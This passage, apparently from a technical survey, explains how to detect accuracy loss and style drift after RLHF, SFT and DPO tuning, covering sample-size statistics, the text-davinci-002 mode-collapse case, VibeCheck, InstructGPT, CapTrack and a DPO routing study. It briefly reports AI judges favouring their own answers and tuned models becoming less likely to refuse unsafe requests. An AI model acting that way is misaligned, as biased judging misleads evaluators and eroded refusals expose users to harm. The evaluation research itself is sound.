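Collecting more answers per prompt helps detect faults that occur occasionally on any prompt, but not faults that only certain kinds of request trigger. If every prompt triggers the fault one time in ten, five answers to each of the 20 prompts give 100 chances to see it, and the probability of missing it falls to about 1 in 38,000. But if one kind of request in ten triggers it every time, only adding new prompts will help. Jo's 800 answers per model measure behaviour on eight questions fairly precisely but provide little evidence about other questions.

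A loss of accuracy is much harder to detect. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, the number needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after tuning. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90 to 85 per cent, n is about 680. With 20 questions per model, the chance of detecting that fall is below 10 per cent. Accuracy would have to drop from 90 to little more than 50 per cent before so small a check would detect it reliably.

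Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed. If tuning turns 10 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, the net fall is again five points, and about 470 shared questions are enough to detect it.

A change in length is far easier to detect. Suppose tuning makes a typical answer 30 per cent longer, and for two prompts in three the ratio of new length to old is within a factor of 1.5 of that average. Then a check with 20 paired prompts has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Counting how many answers became longer and how many became shorter can be enough. If tuning had no effect on length, 15 or more of the 20 answers would change in the same direction in only about 4 per cent of checks.

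Small checks can detect style drift with far fewer answers than they need to detect lost accuracy. A change of style tends to show in most answers, and every answer provides a measurement of length, while a five-point loss of accuracy changes only a few answers in a hundred. So "the answers got longer but I saw no new mistakes" is good evidence about length but very weak evidence about mistakes. Showing that accuracy has held requires an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable loss set in advance.

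### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, is the best-known small check in this area, but it led readers to blame the wrong training method. It compared striking samples from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with samples from davinci, the original GPT-3.

Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer and each person must decide, while davinci's replies varied widely. For a random whole number up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. In a comic story about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot, text-davinci-002 repeatedly had the narrator leave soon after the story began.

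The post also describes a test of how strongly the model favoured particular answers. The experimenter inserted a sentence about people who naively mistake shadows for substance into the middle of the reply about bugs, then let the model continue at temperature 0. The new version ended with the same sentence as the original, word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense without first becoming more varied. This was evidence that tuning had done more than sharpen the original probabilities the way a lower temperature would.

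The original title attributed these effects to RLHF. Several sources then told the author that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, that method was supervised fine-tuning on people's example answers and on highly rated answers from models. OpenAI did use RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out after the post.

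text-davinci-002 was easy to mistake for a model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation described it as an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF. The author had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the mistake. The model's narrow, overconfident answers also seemed to confirm the assumption, because people expected such answers from reinforcement learning.

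Other researchers at Conjecture later tried the prompts on text-davinci-003 and did not find the strong preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. They also replaced the davinci baseline with code-davinci-002, a later model that was probably the real starting point for both tuned models. The first comparison had therefore mixed the effects of tuning with those of different pretraining.

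The lawyer story's ending did not depend on tuning. When the researchers gave the story's opening to davinci, the untuned model, a character left in six of ten continuations. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, but the result still shows that an ending can look like a product of tuning when the untuned model often writes it too.

Text-davinci-002 gave the noncommittal reply about bugs less often than the samples suggested. A reader who looked up the probabilities for the bare question found that the model began that reply about 36 per cent of the time and said plainly that bugs are real about half of the time. Another reader had guessed from the post that the noncommittal share was closer to 90 per cent. Adding a request to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of plain answers above 95 per cent, so the model could still produce the fact.

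These checks don't rule out that RLHF narrows a model's output. The attempt that failed to reproduce the effect used only a handful of prompts, most of them about random numbers, and the same researchers noted that GPT-4's probabilities on test questions became more concentrated after RLHF. Measuring entropy at each token can also miss repetition that a reader would notice at once. Christiano recalled an RLHF model at OpenAI, trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, that turned every story into a wedding party. Such a model could have many likely next words at every step and still reach the same ending each time.

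RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. OpenAI selected highly rated answers from all of its models for the supervised training, and some of those models may have been trained with RLHF. People's ratings could therefore have narrowed the range of text-davinci-002's answers even though it never went through reinforcement learning.

The samples were evidence that text-davinci-002 and davinci behaved differently, but the difference might have come from the pretraining, the example answers or the choice of highly rated samples. Even comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have used different data for each.

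### From impressions to measured traits

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that starts with impressions of this kind and then tests them on other answers. The paper defines a "vibe" as an axis on which people can see that two texts differ, such as formal to friendly.

The system first has GPT-4o read about 20 prompts with both models' answers, usually five prompts at a time. GPT-4o proposes axes and describes the low and high end of each. The system then merges axes with similar meanings, leaving about ten.

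Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then act as judges on a larger set. For each pair of answers and each axis, a judge gives a score of 1 if model A's answer is higher, −1 if lower, and 0 if the two are about equal or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge scores every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as 0. The system averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero.

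An axis survives only if the judges agree on it and it separates the models. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, must be at least 0.2. If chance alone would make them agree on half of the pairs, they need to agree on at least 60 per cent. Separation is the average score over all pairs and must be at least 0.05. An axis on which model A is higher for 40 per cent of prompts and lower for 30 per cent has a separation of 0.10 and would pass easily. Both thresholds are lenient, so the accuracy of the final predictions on fresh pairs is a more important test.

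The system fits two simple statistical models to the scores, one to predict which language model wrote an answer and the other to predict which answer people preferred. GPT-4o then proposes new axes based on the pairs for which the system predicted the wrong language model. Dunlap and colleagues found little improvement after three to five rounds.

The first test compared VibeCheck with human readers. An earlier study had asked 200 people to look at answers from ChatGPT and from humans, and had drawn ten observations from their reports. VibeCheck found traits that matched eight of them, some only loosely. It missed that ChatGPT sticks closely to the question while people digress, and that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. The second omission is more serious because that observation most directly concerns accuracy, and readers can't tell that a fact is invented without checking it.

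VibeCheck used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. Llama 3 70B won about as often there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it scored lower on standard tests. VibeCheck found Llama friendlier and funnier, with more formatting and examples and fewer comments on ethics. On new pairs of answers, these traits identified which model wrote an answer about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a fixed list of ten common traits. They predicted people's votes only about 60 per cent of the time, which was no better than the fixed list and compares with 50 per cent for guessing.

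Preferences also depended on the task. Responses with humour and emotional language tended to win on writing prompts but lose on science and coding prompts, where careful reasoning mattered most.

Dunlap and colleagues separated style from correctness more cleanly in a test on mathematics problems, using only those that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had solved. The traits still identified which model had written a solution 97 per cent of the time, mainly because Llama divided its solutions into labelled steps and explained them at greater length.

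The same test is much weaker evidence about preference. The traits predicted the preferred solution 73 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's solution won 76 per cent of the comparisons, so always predicting a win for GPT-4o would have done at least as well. The preferences also came from two AI judges, one of them GPT-4o, and AI judges can favour their own answers.

Judges also make factual mistakes. In one problem, the models had to say which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. Llama 3 70B answered "down" and GPT-4 correctly answered "to the left", but the judge rated Llama higher on technical accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues add that a trait may correlate with winning without causing it, since an accurate answer may also seem more engaging. Repeated runs can also produce different lists of traits, they note. They compared models from different companies, but the procedure works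 on any two sets of answers, including those from one model before and after tuning.

### Running a sound small check

Several of these precautions also apply when a person reads answers by hand. The most useful is to choose the prompts, and decide what counts as a fault, before seeing any output. Otherwise, someone could make almost any model look strange by trying many prompts and keeping the strangest replies. The prompts should include some questions with known answers and some requests unlike those in the tuning data, because forgetting shows up on such requests.

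Looking for many traits at once creates a similar problem. If a reader compares two models on 20 independent traits and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A trait that stands out in one set of answers therefore needs a second test on new prompts, which is why VibeCheck discovers traits on some pairs and tests its predictions on others.

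Whoever reads the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. Someone who expects tuning to make a model bland will tend to see blandness in the tuned model's answers. Hiding the names and shuffling the order of each pair helps only partly, because a reader may soon recognize a model by its headings or greetings. For questions with definite answers, marking the content against a key written in advance is safer.

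Each prompt needs several answers from each model, sampled at the same temperature and shown in the same layout. Comparing two batches from the same model in the same way also helps. If a reader finds as many differences between those batches as between the models, the check has mostly measured chance.

Finally, the comparison should include the reference model, usually the SFT model, along with the base and preference-tuned models. If the SFT model's stories already break off early, the preference stage didn't introduce the fault. If the SFT model finishes its stories and the preference-tuned model doesn't, the fault arose during preference tuning, though one run isn't enough to tell whether the preferences or some other detail of the run caused it.

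## Benchmark suites run before and after tuning

Twenty prompts are too few to show whether tuning has made a model less accurate, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of hundreds or thousands of questions with rules for scoring the answers. Running the same benchmarks before and after tuning shows which kinds of task the model got better or worse at. Two of the best-known comparisons for RLHF came out within a month of each other in 2022 and reached different conclusions about whether tuning makes large models worse at any tasks.

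### Losses on public tasks in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested every version of InstructGPT on public language tasks. The largest models have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The table gives their scores on prompts with no solved examples.

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a paragraph) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
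| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a paragraph) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a text) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The first three tasks use F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. Translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the last two tasks use the percentage of correct choices.

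After ordinary RLHF, the model scored 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0, 15 points below it on translation, and less than half as high on DROP. But its RTE score rose by 14 points, which chance would not easily explain even though the test has only 277 questions.

The SFT column helps show which stage caused each loss. On DROP, about 12 of the 14 points were already lost after SFT. On SQuAD 2.0 and translation, most of the loss appeared only after reinforcement learning, and on QuAC the score rose after SFT and then fell by 11 points. This split is approximate because the RLHF runs didn't start from the exact SFT model in the table. That model was trained on the example answers 16 times, while the RLHF runs started from a model trained on them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

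With solved examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so SFT seems to have changed the model's default behavior without reducing its ability. The RLHF model scored only 27.8 with the same examples. On SQuAD 2.0, also with examples, it scored 52.0 and GPT-3 scored 69.8. The RLHF model's losses are more likely to reflect lost ability, although the scoring may exaggerate them. F1 penalizes extra words, so if the right answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest group was 25 to 44" scores about 0.6 instead of 1.

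To undo the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the RLHF objective:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ E[ln π(z)]

Here z is a piece of text from the pretraining data, so the new term rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well. The weight γ was 27.8. Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time but had little effect on how often labellers preferred the model's answers.

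Without examples in the prompt, the mix recovered nearly four-fifths of the points lost on SQuAD 2.0 and about two-thirds of those lost on translation, but only 2 of the 14 lost on DROP. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. With examples, it matched GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0 and came within 2 points of it on DROP and about 3 on translation.

Strengthening the KL penalty was simpler than adding the pretraining term, but it worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD 2.0 still didn't fully recover. This may be because the penalty applies only to the training prompts, which were mostly English requests from customers, whereas the pretraining term also covers other kinds of text.

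The mix didn't protect the model indefinitely. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, with three random seeds, its scores on both tasks started above GPT-3's but later fell slightly below them.

### Do larger models lose less?

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported that RLHF caused almost no loss of benchmark accuracy in its large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy on seven benchmarks covering exam questions, common sense, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. Small models became much less accurate. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when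 it did.

When prompts included examples, large models scored about the same before and after RLHF, which suggests that RLHF made them better at answering a question without examples but didn't add much to what they could do. The gains did not extend to the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. In a separate test, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already trained on computer code. Those models got better at programming, although the preference data came from ordinary conversation.

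*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, quotes the Anthropic paper's estimate that the tax affects models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The post treats RLHF as an early example of commercially worthwhile alignment work, because companies adopt it to stay competitive. One commenter replied that RLHF should be compared with the same training aimed only at helpfulness, not harmlessness. Against that baseline, a model that refuses some requests would probably still show a tax. Commercial adoption is also weak evidence about accuracy, since customers may prefer a tuned model because it is easier to use.

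Bai and colleagues expected size to help because larger models learn from fewer examples and, in earlier research on other kinds of training, forgot less. They also mention that the preference data may have contributed to the small models' losses. Their 52-billion-parameter models wrote the answers that people compared, so reward models trained on those comparisons may have scored a small model's answers less reliably.

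The InstructGPT results give a reason to doubt that size protects a model. Without the pretraining mix, RLHF cost the largest model the most:

| Points lost from GPT-3 to RLHF | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| DROP | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| French to English | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |

Larger models scored higher before tuning, but the 175-billion-parameter model lost the largest share of its score on all three tasks. The same was true when the prompts included solved examples.

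The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the biggest InstructGPT losses came on tasks where the model writes its own answer. The largest InstructGPT model lost only 4 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark used in both studies. TriviaQA, Anthropic's exception, has no options. Neither does the last-word test, but the large Anthropic models improved on it.

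Bai and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed set of answers can be unreliable after RLHF, which narrows a model's output so much that every permitted answer may become unlikely. For example, their tuned models were less than a tenth as likely as untuned ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father", so comparing the probabilities of two such words would mostly measure noise.

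More recent evidence doesn't support a general rule about size. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tuned seven models with between 4 and 80 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much capability it lost, though smaller models lost more on a few skills, including citing sources correctly. The comparison with the Anthropic result is indirect, because developers had already tuned the seven models and the main experiments used DPO and SFT. But the study gives little reason to expect that models above 10 billion parameters will avoid losses or that smaller ones will always have them.

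### Testing more than knowledge

CapTrack is a collection of 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified, which Thede and colleagues at Thomson Reuters and several German research institutes use to compare a model with itself before tuning. It sorts capabilities into three groups, close to the distinction between ability, default behaviour and format:

| Group | What it covers | Example of a test |
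|---|---|---|
| CAN | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a given text, truthfulness, and robustness to rewording, new topics and other languages | Arithmetic problems in ten languages |
| WILL | Willingness to answer, completeness, length and formatting | Average length of replies to everyday requests |
| HOW | Following instructions, output format, use of tools, consistency over a conversation, long inputs and citations | A mathematics answer in a prescribed data format |

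The researchers built several tests by altering existing questions. They had a language model reword exam questions to see whether the tuned model still answered them correctly. To test how a model handles an incomplete request, they cut the question off the end of a long prompt and checked whether the model tried to respond or refused.

The researchers count about 19,300 samples in the suite, but the subsets they list add up to 14,541. The higher figure may count some questions again in their altered forms. The suite uses these samples to compute 52 measures, 14 of which rely on GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge decides narrow questions, such as whether the source text supports a single claim, and a program combines its decisions. When the researchers repeated the scoring with other judges, the measured changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

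CapTrack reports each change relative to the starting model:

change = (score after − score before) / score before

Changes are relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80 to 72 and a fall from 20 to 18 are both changes of −10 per cent. Thede and colleagues call a loss of 1 to 5 per cent minor and one of more than 20 per cent catastrophic. They define forgetting as any systematic change that harms a model's skills, behaviour or reliability. Shorter answers and fewer bullet points also lower the score, although some users would welcome both. They acknowledge that whether such a change is harmful depends on the application.

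### SFT and DPO under the same conditions

The seven models were released assistants from three families: Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. Thede and colleagues trained them further for legal and medical work. SFT (which they call instruction fine-tuning) used 60,000 examples, half from the target field. DPO used 126,000 preference pairs, about 40 per cent from that field. They trained some models with SFT alone, some with DPO alone and some with SFT followed by DPO, making one pass through the data at each stage.

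SFT caused much larger losses than DPO. To check that the amount or type of data didn't cause the difference, the researchers ran a controlled comparison in which both methods had the same number of samples, share of specialist data, learning rate and batch size. DPO lost 2 to 3 per cent on average, both in this comparison and in the main experiment, while SFT lost about 13 per cent.

Equal learning rates don't guarantee that two methods move a model equally far or improve it equally at legal work. This is less of a concern in the main experiment, which used learning rates chosen to give the two methods similar results in the target field. Since DPO was much gentler in both comparisons, the finding is fairly strong for these models.

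The preference objective alone may not explain the improvement. The training settings include an "RPO α" of 0.2. In common training software, this parameter adds a small term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. That would help keep those answers from becoming less likely, a known fault of plain DPO. The data also differed in form, even when its quantity and subject matched.

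The 13 per cent includes changes of style, so it does not measure loss of skill alone. In the legal experiments, SFT cut the length measure by 39 per cent for Gemma and 36 per cent for Llama, and formatting such as bullets and tables by more than 40 per cent for both. Knowledge, which also covers mathematics and code, fell by only about 11 per cent for Gemma and 4 per cent for Llama, and stayed stable for Qwen.

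SFT also badly harmed some skills. Llama's scores fell by 29 per cent in other languages, 13.5 per cent for following instructions, and 17 per cent for consistency over a conversation. Gemma became 55 per cent less likely to attempt the prompts with a missing question. This result is hard to judge, because refusing to guess can be sensible.

### Where DPO caused losses

DPO's average effect was small, but some areas changed more than others. In the legal experiments, it left knowledge nearly intact, and Llama's reasoning score fell by only 1.2 per cent. But performance in other languages dropped by about 9 per cent in the affected models. Llama and Qwen accounted for most of this drop, and Gemma was largely unaffected.

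DPO also shortened answers by up to 6.7 per cent. Preference tuning has a reputation for making answers longer, so the direction of the change evidently depends on the starting model and on what the preference data rewards. These models were already chat assistants, and some of the new pairs rewarded clear, well-organized professional advice.

After tuning, Llama became 7 per cent less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and Qwen 1 per cent less likely. Qwen also lost about 5 per cent on choosing and calling external tools. When the researchers tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the medium-sized models, average scores fell about as much as with DPO, but some models' scores for following instructions fell further.

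Applying DPO after SFT partly reversed the damage. Llama's score for covering the important points had fallen by 14 per cent after SFT, but after DPO it was 5 per cent above its original level. The loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent. DPO also reversed some of the losses in mathematics, but it only partly restored consistency over a conversation.

This recovery may come from the reference model used in DPO, rather than from the model relearning its old skills from preferences. Thede and colleagues describe the reference model as the original released assistant. If they also used it in the runs that began with SFT, the ideal result of DPO would be an adjusted version of the original assistant, and training towards it could undo some of what SFT had changed. Running DPO on the SFT model, with a copy of that model as the reference, would test this explanation.

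The largest limit on these results is that Alibaba, Meta and Google had already trained the seven models to follow instructions and act as assistants. CapTrack therefore measures the losses from an extra round of tuning, and a model's first round of preference tuning could cause larger or smaller ones. Much of the drift in length and formatting may be the loss of habits that the original developers had trained into the models, few of which a base model would have.

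The study repeated each evaluation three times, but these repeats don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same model again. The evaluations used a temperature of 0, so they don't measure whether repeated answers became more alike.

### How a stable average can hide a change

Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and by 0.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A developer who ran only these two tests would have missed that the model's performance in other languages had fallen by 16.4 per cent and that its answers had become about 4 per cent less wordy.

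An average over many tests can hide a large drop in one of them. If one of CapTrack's 52 measures fell by 16.4 per cent and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.3 per cent. The average also depends on which tests the designers include. For example, a suite with ten knowledge tests and one language test gives little weight to a loss of languages.

Different capabilities also tend to change independently. Thede and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of capabilities across their models and training methods. Two-thirds of the correlations were below 0.3 in size, and the median was 0.21. At the median, a change in one capability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other, so a knowledge test gives very little information about changes in a model's multilingual or conversational ability.

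Changes in answer length, formatting and consistency over a conversation did correlate, possibly because a shift towards short replies affected all three. For example, a short reply to a second question might omit a condition the user set in the first and lose marks for consistency, even though the model could have followed the condition.

### Changing the data or limiting the update

The specialist subject matter of the legal and medical data was not the main cause of the losses. Thede and colleagues tested this on their medium-sized models by replacing the legal mixture with the same amount of general training data from Tülu 3. The general data caused slightly greater losses in mathematics and reasoning, but smaller ones in handling reworded questions and covering the important points. It also reduced the models' refusals of unsafe requests more than the legal data did.

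They also tried two ways to limit how much tuning changed the model, concentrating on SFT because it did the most damage. The first was model merging, which combines the tuned model's weights with the original's. Their merging method, TIES, keeps only the largest changes to the weights (here a tenth of them) and resolves conflicts between those changes before combining the models. The second was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The rank setting controls how many are added.

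Both methods reduced the losses, but only by giving up some of the improvement in legal work. Using a larger share of the tuned model in merging, or a higher rank in LoRA, improved legal performance but increased forgetting. No setting kept the full benefit of tuning without its side effects, although a developer who needs only part of the benefit can choose a smaller share or a lower rank.

Adding pretraining text to InstructGPT's training, by contrast, recovered several lost scores with little change in labellers' preferences. This may be because the pretraining term directly rewards the model for keeping particular abilities, while merging and LoRA limit useful and harmful changes alike. The two studies also used different models and tuning methods, so comparing them doesn't show which approach is better.

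### Equal scores before DPO, different results after it

Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can respond differently to the same preference tuning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, showed this with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They copied it early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million more. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

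Both copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, they scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. Lu and colleagues then ran the same DPO on both, using 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

DPO lowered the web-text model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model's by 24.0 points. On one test of unsafe requests, the rates fell by 52 and 36 points. Each figure is an average over three runs, which differed little. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of an answer, and a separate classifier gave the same result in at least 97 per cent of cases.

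These are losses of a default behaviour that SFT had taught, and they don't show that either model became less capable. They are far larger than the drop in refusals that CapTrack found after DPO, which is another reason not to treat CapTrack's average of 2 to 3 per cent as typical of DPO. The OLMo models were small and early in their training, and their preference data was different.

When Lu and colleagues gave a model safety text first and web text afterwards, it didn't get the same protection as when the safety text came last. The effect also almost disappeared when the added text was only a few hundredths of 1 per cent of the earlier pretraining. The main experiment added 500 million tokens, or about 1 per cent, but the same amount would be only about 0.01 per cent for a model that has already seen 4 trillion tokens.

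## Accuracy on simple tasks and errors made by the scorer

Many benchmark questions need only a label, a number or a short record as the answer, so a program can score them by comparing each answer with a key. If the score drops after tuning, the model may be getting more answers wrong, or the program may be failing to recognize right answers. To find out which, researchers have to read the answers marked wrong or score them in more than one way.

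### Why a short answer can fail

Suppose a model reads a passage from a company's annual report and has to write a short record naming the section the passage comes from. The answer key lists "Item 1". If the model writes "Item 7", the content is wrong. If it writes a paragraph about the company and no record, it has broken the format. If it writes "1", the answer is right but written differently from the key. If it begins with a long analysis and reaches a length limit before the record, nobody can tell whether the answer would have been right.

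Even when the content of an answer is wrong, the model may still have the knowledge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found an apparent loss of common sense after SFT and reinforcement learning that persisted across twelve versions of the experiment. When the researchers asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using textbook summaries, newspaper segments and short chats. It measured d′, the sensitivity of a model's answers to the distinction it has to make. d′ fell clearly in six of 18 comparisons, but not in every model or kind of text. The paper attributes the change to how models turn their internal representations into answers. Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning.

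Tuning can also teach a model conversational habits that break a required format. *SciIF* (2026) reports that chat models often add introductions and explanations where an instruction calls for a tight output. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed an instruction to avoid colons in only 66 per cent of its answers, because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

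*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) attributes such failures to RLHF, on weaker evidence. GPT-5 wrote 149 words about impressionism when the limit was 35, but only 24 after the researchers removed what they call helpfulness signals. They describe this as an RLHF ablation, but outsiders can't retrain GPT-5, so they can't have removed the effects of its RLHF training. The result shows that GPT-5 could keep to the limit, but it doesn't show why the model had exceeded it.

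Length limits matter because a tuned model may write longer explanations than it did before. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a long-reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, with a limit of 512 tokens. The model was right on 99 per cent of the problems it finished and 32 per cent of those where the limit cut it off. Harder problems probably need longer solutions, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of replies with no extractable answer from 9.8 to 3.3 per cent.

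*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that a scoring program could not read 12.4 per cent of a small model's answers on MMLU, compared with 5.4 per cent of a larger model's. Most of the unreadable answers had hit the length limit, so the limit can account for part of a measured difference in accuracy between models.

### Three tasks after the same DPO training

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, distinguished several of these failures in a DPO experiment on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The model first went through SFT on 862 examples about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, then DPO on 549 preference pairs on the same subject. In 378 pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, while the rejected one was about half as long and left out the numbers, dates and section references.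 In the other 171, both answers called a software tool, but the rejected one named the wrong tool.

Training took 180 steps with eight pairs each, so it used each pair two or three times. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds.

The training objective differs from ordinary DPO in two ways. It uses the average log-probability per token, ℓ(y) = ln π(y|x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, so that a long answer doesn't get a larger margin just by being long. It also adds a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely:

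m = β {[ℓ(y_w) − ℓ_ref(y_w)] − [ℓ(y_l) − ℓ_ref(y_l)]}

L = −ln σ(m) − λ ℓ(y_w), with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.5

The last part, the retention term, is a known remedy for likelihood displacement.

Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each. The "before" scores come from the SFT model, so the changes in score occurred during the DPO stage.

| Task | Required answer | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points |
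|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A company's stock symbol, a section and a filing date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| JSON tool call | A tool's name and its inputs, in the data format JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Routing accuracy fell by 17 to 45 points in all eight runs. Accuracy on tool calls fell much less. Across the eight runs, 45 of 1,280 tool calls changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right. Of these 45, 42 had the wrong content (35 gave the wrong stock symbol and seven named the wrong tool) and three broke the format.

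### When the routing errors appeared

Yuan tested the model at step 20, at the points where the training margin m first reached 1, 3 and 5, and at the end of training. For routing, the scorer counted an answer as a format break if it did not begin with one of the five labels, but it allowed extra text after the label.

| Point in training | Correct | Format break | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
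| Step 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Margin 1 (steps 24–30) | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| Margin 3 (steps 84–98) | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Margin 5 (steps 112–138) | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| End (step 180) | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The model's accuracy fell about 12 points within the first 30 steps, nearly all because it gave wrong labels. It fell another 23 points between margins 1 and 3, when format breaks became common. Yuan used the full learning rate from the first step, which may have caused some of the earliest drop.

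The format breaks were mostly invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which the model built from words in the question, so training on long answers had not simply made it write essays instead of labels. The 16-token limit was not the cause either, since it cut off only 6 of the 251 format breaks at margin 3 and every valid label fit within it.

After margin 3, accuracy recovered by about 5 points because format breaks fell by 9 points, even though wrong labels rose by 4. At the end of training, format breaks could account for at most 10.6 of the 30 points lost. The rest were wrong choices among valid labels. A more forgiving scorer would not recover the invented labels either, because they don't identify any of the five categories.

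The model may still have been able to sort questions despite giving wrong labels. Yuan let it write freely instead of restricting it to the five labels, and solved examples in the prompt might have restored some accuracy. The SFT data included 130 routing examples, so DPO may have damaged a recently learned behavior.

Yuan also measured how likely the model was to write each correct answer. The average log-probability per token fell by 1.47 nats for routing, 1.04 for tool calls and 0.15 for extraction, so a typical token of the correct answer kept about 23, 35 and 86 per cent of its former probability, respectively. Tool calls lost almost as much probability as routing but far less accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the model always wrote its most likely token in these tests, so an answer changed only when another token became more likely than the correct one. The comparison is approximate,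 because Yuan measured the probabilities with the model's full-precision weights but generated the answers with weights compressed to 4 bits.

### Strict and tolerant scoring

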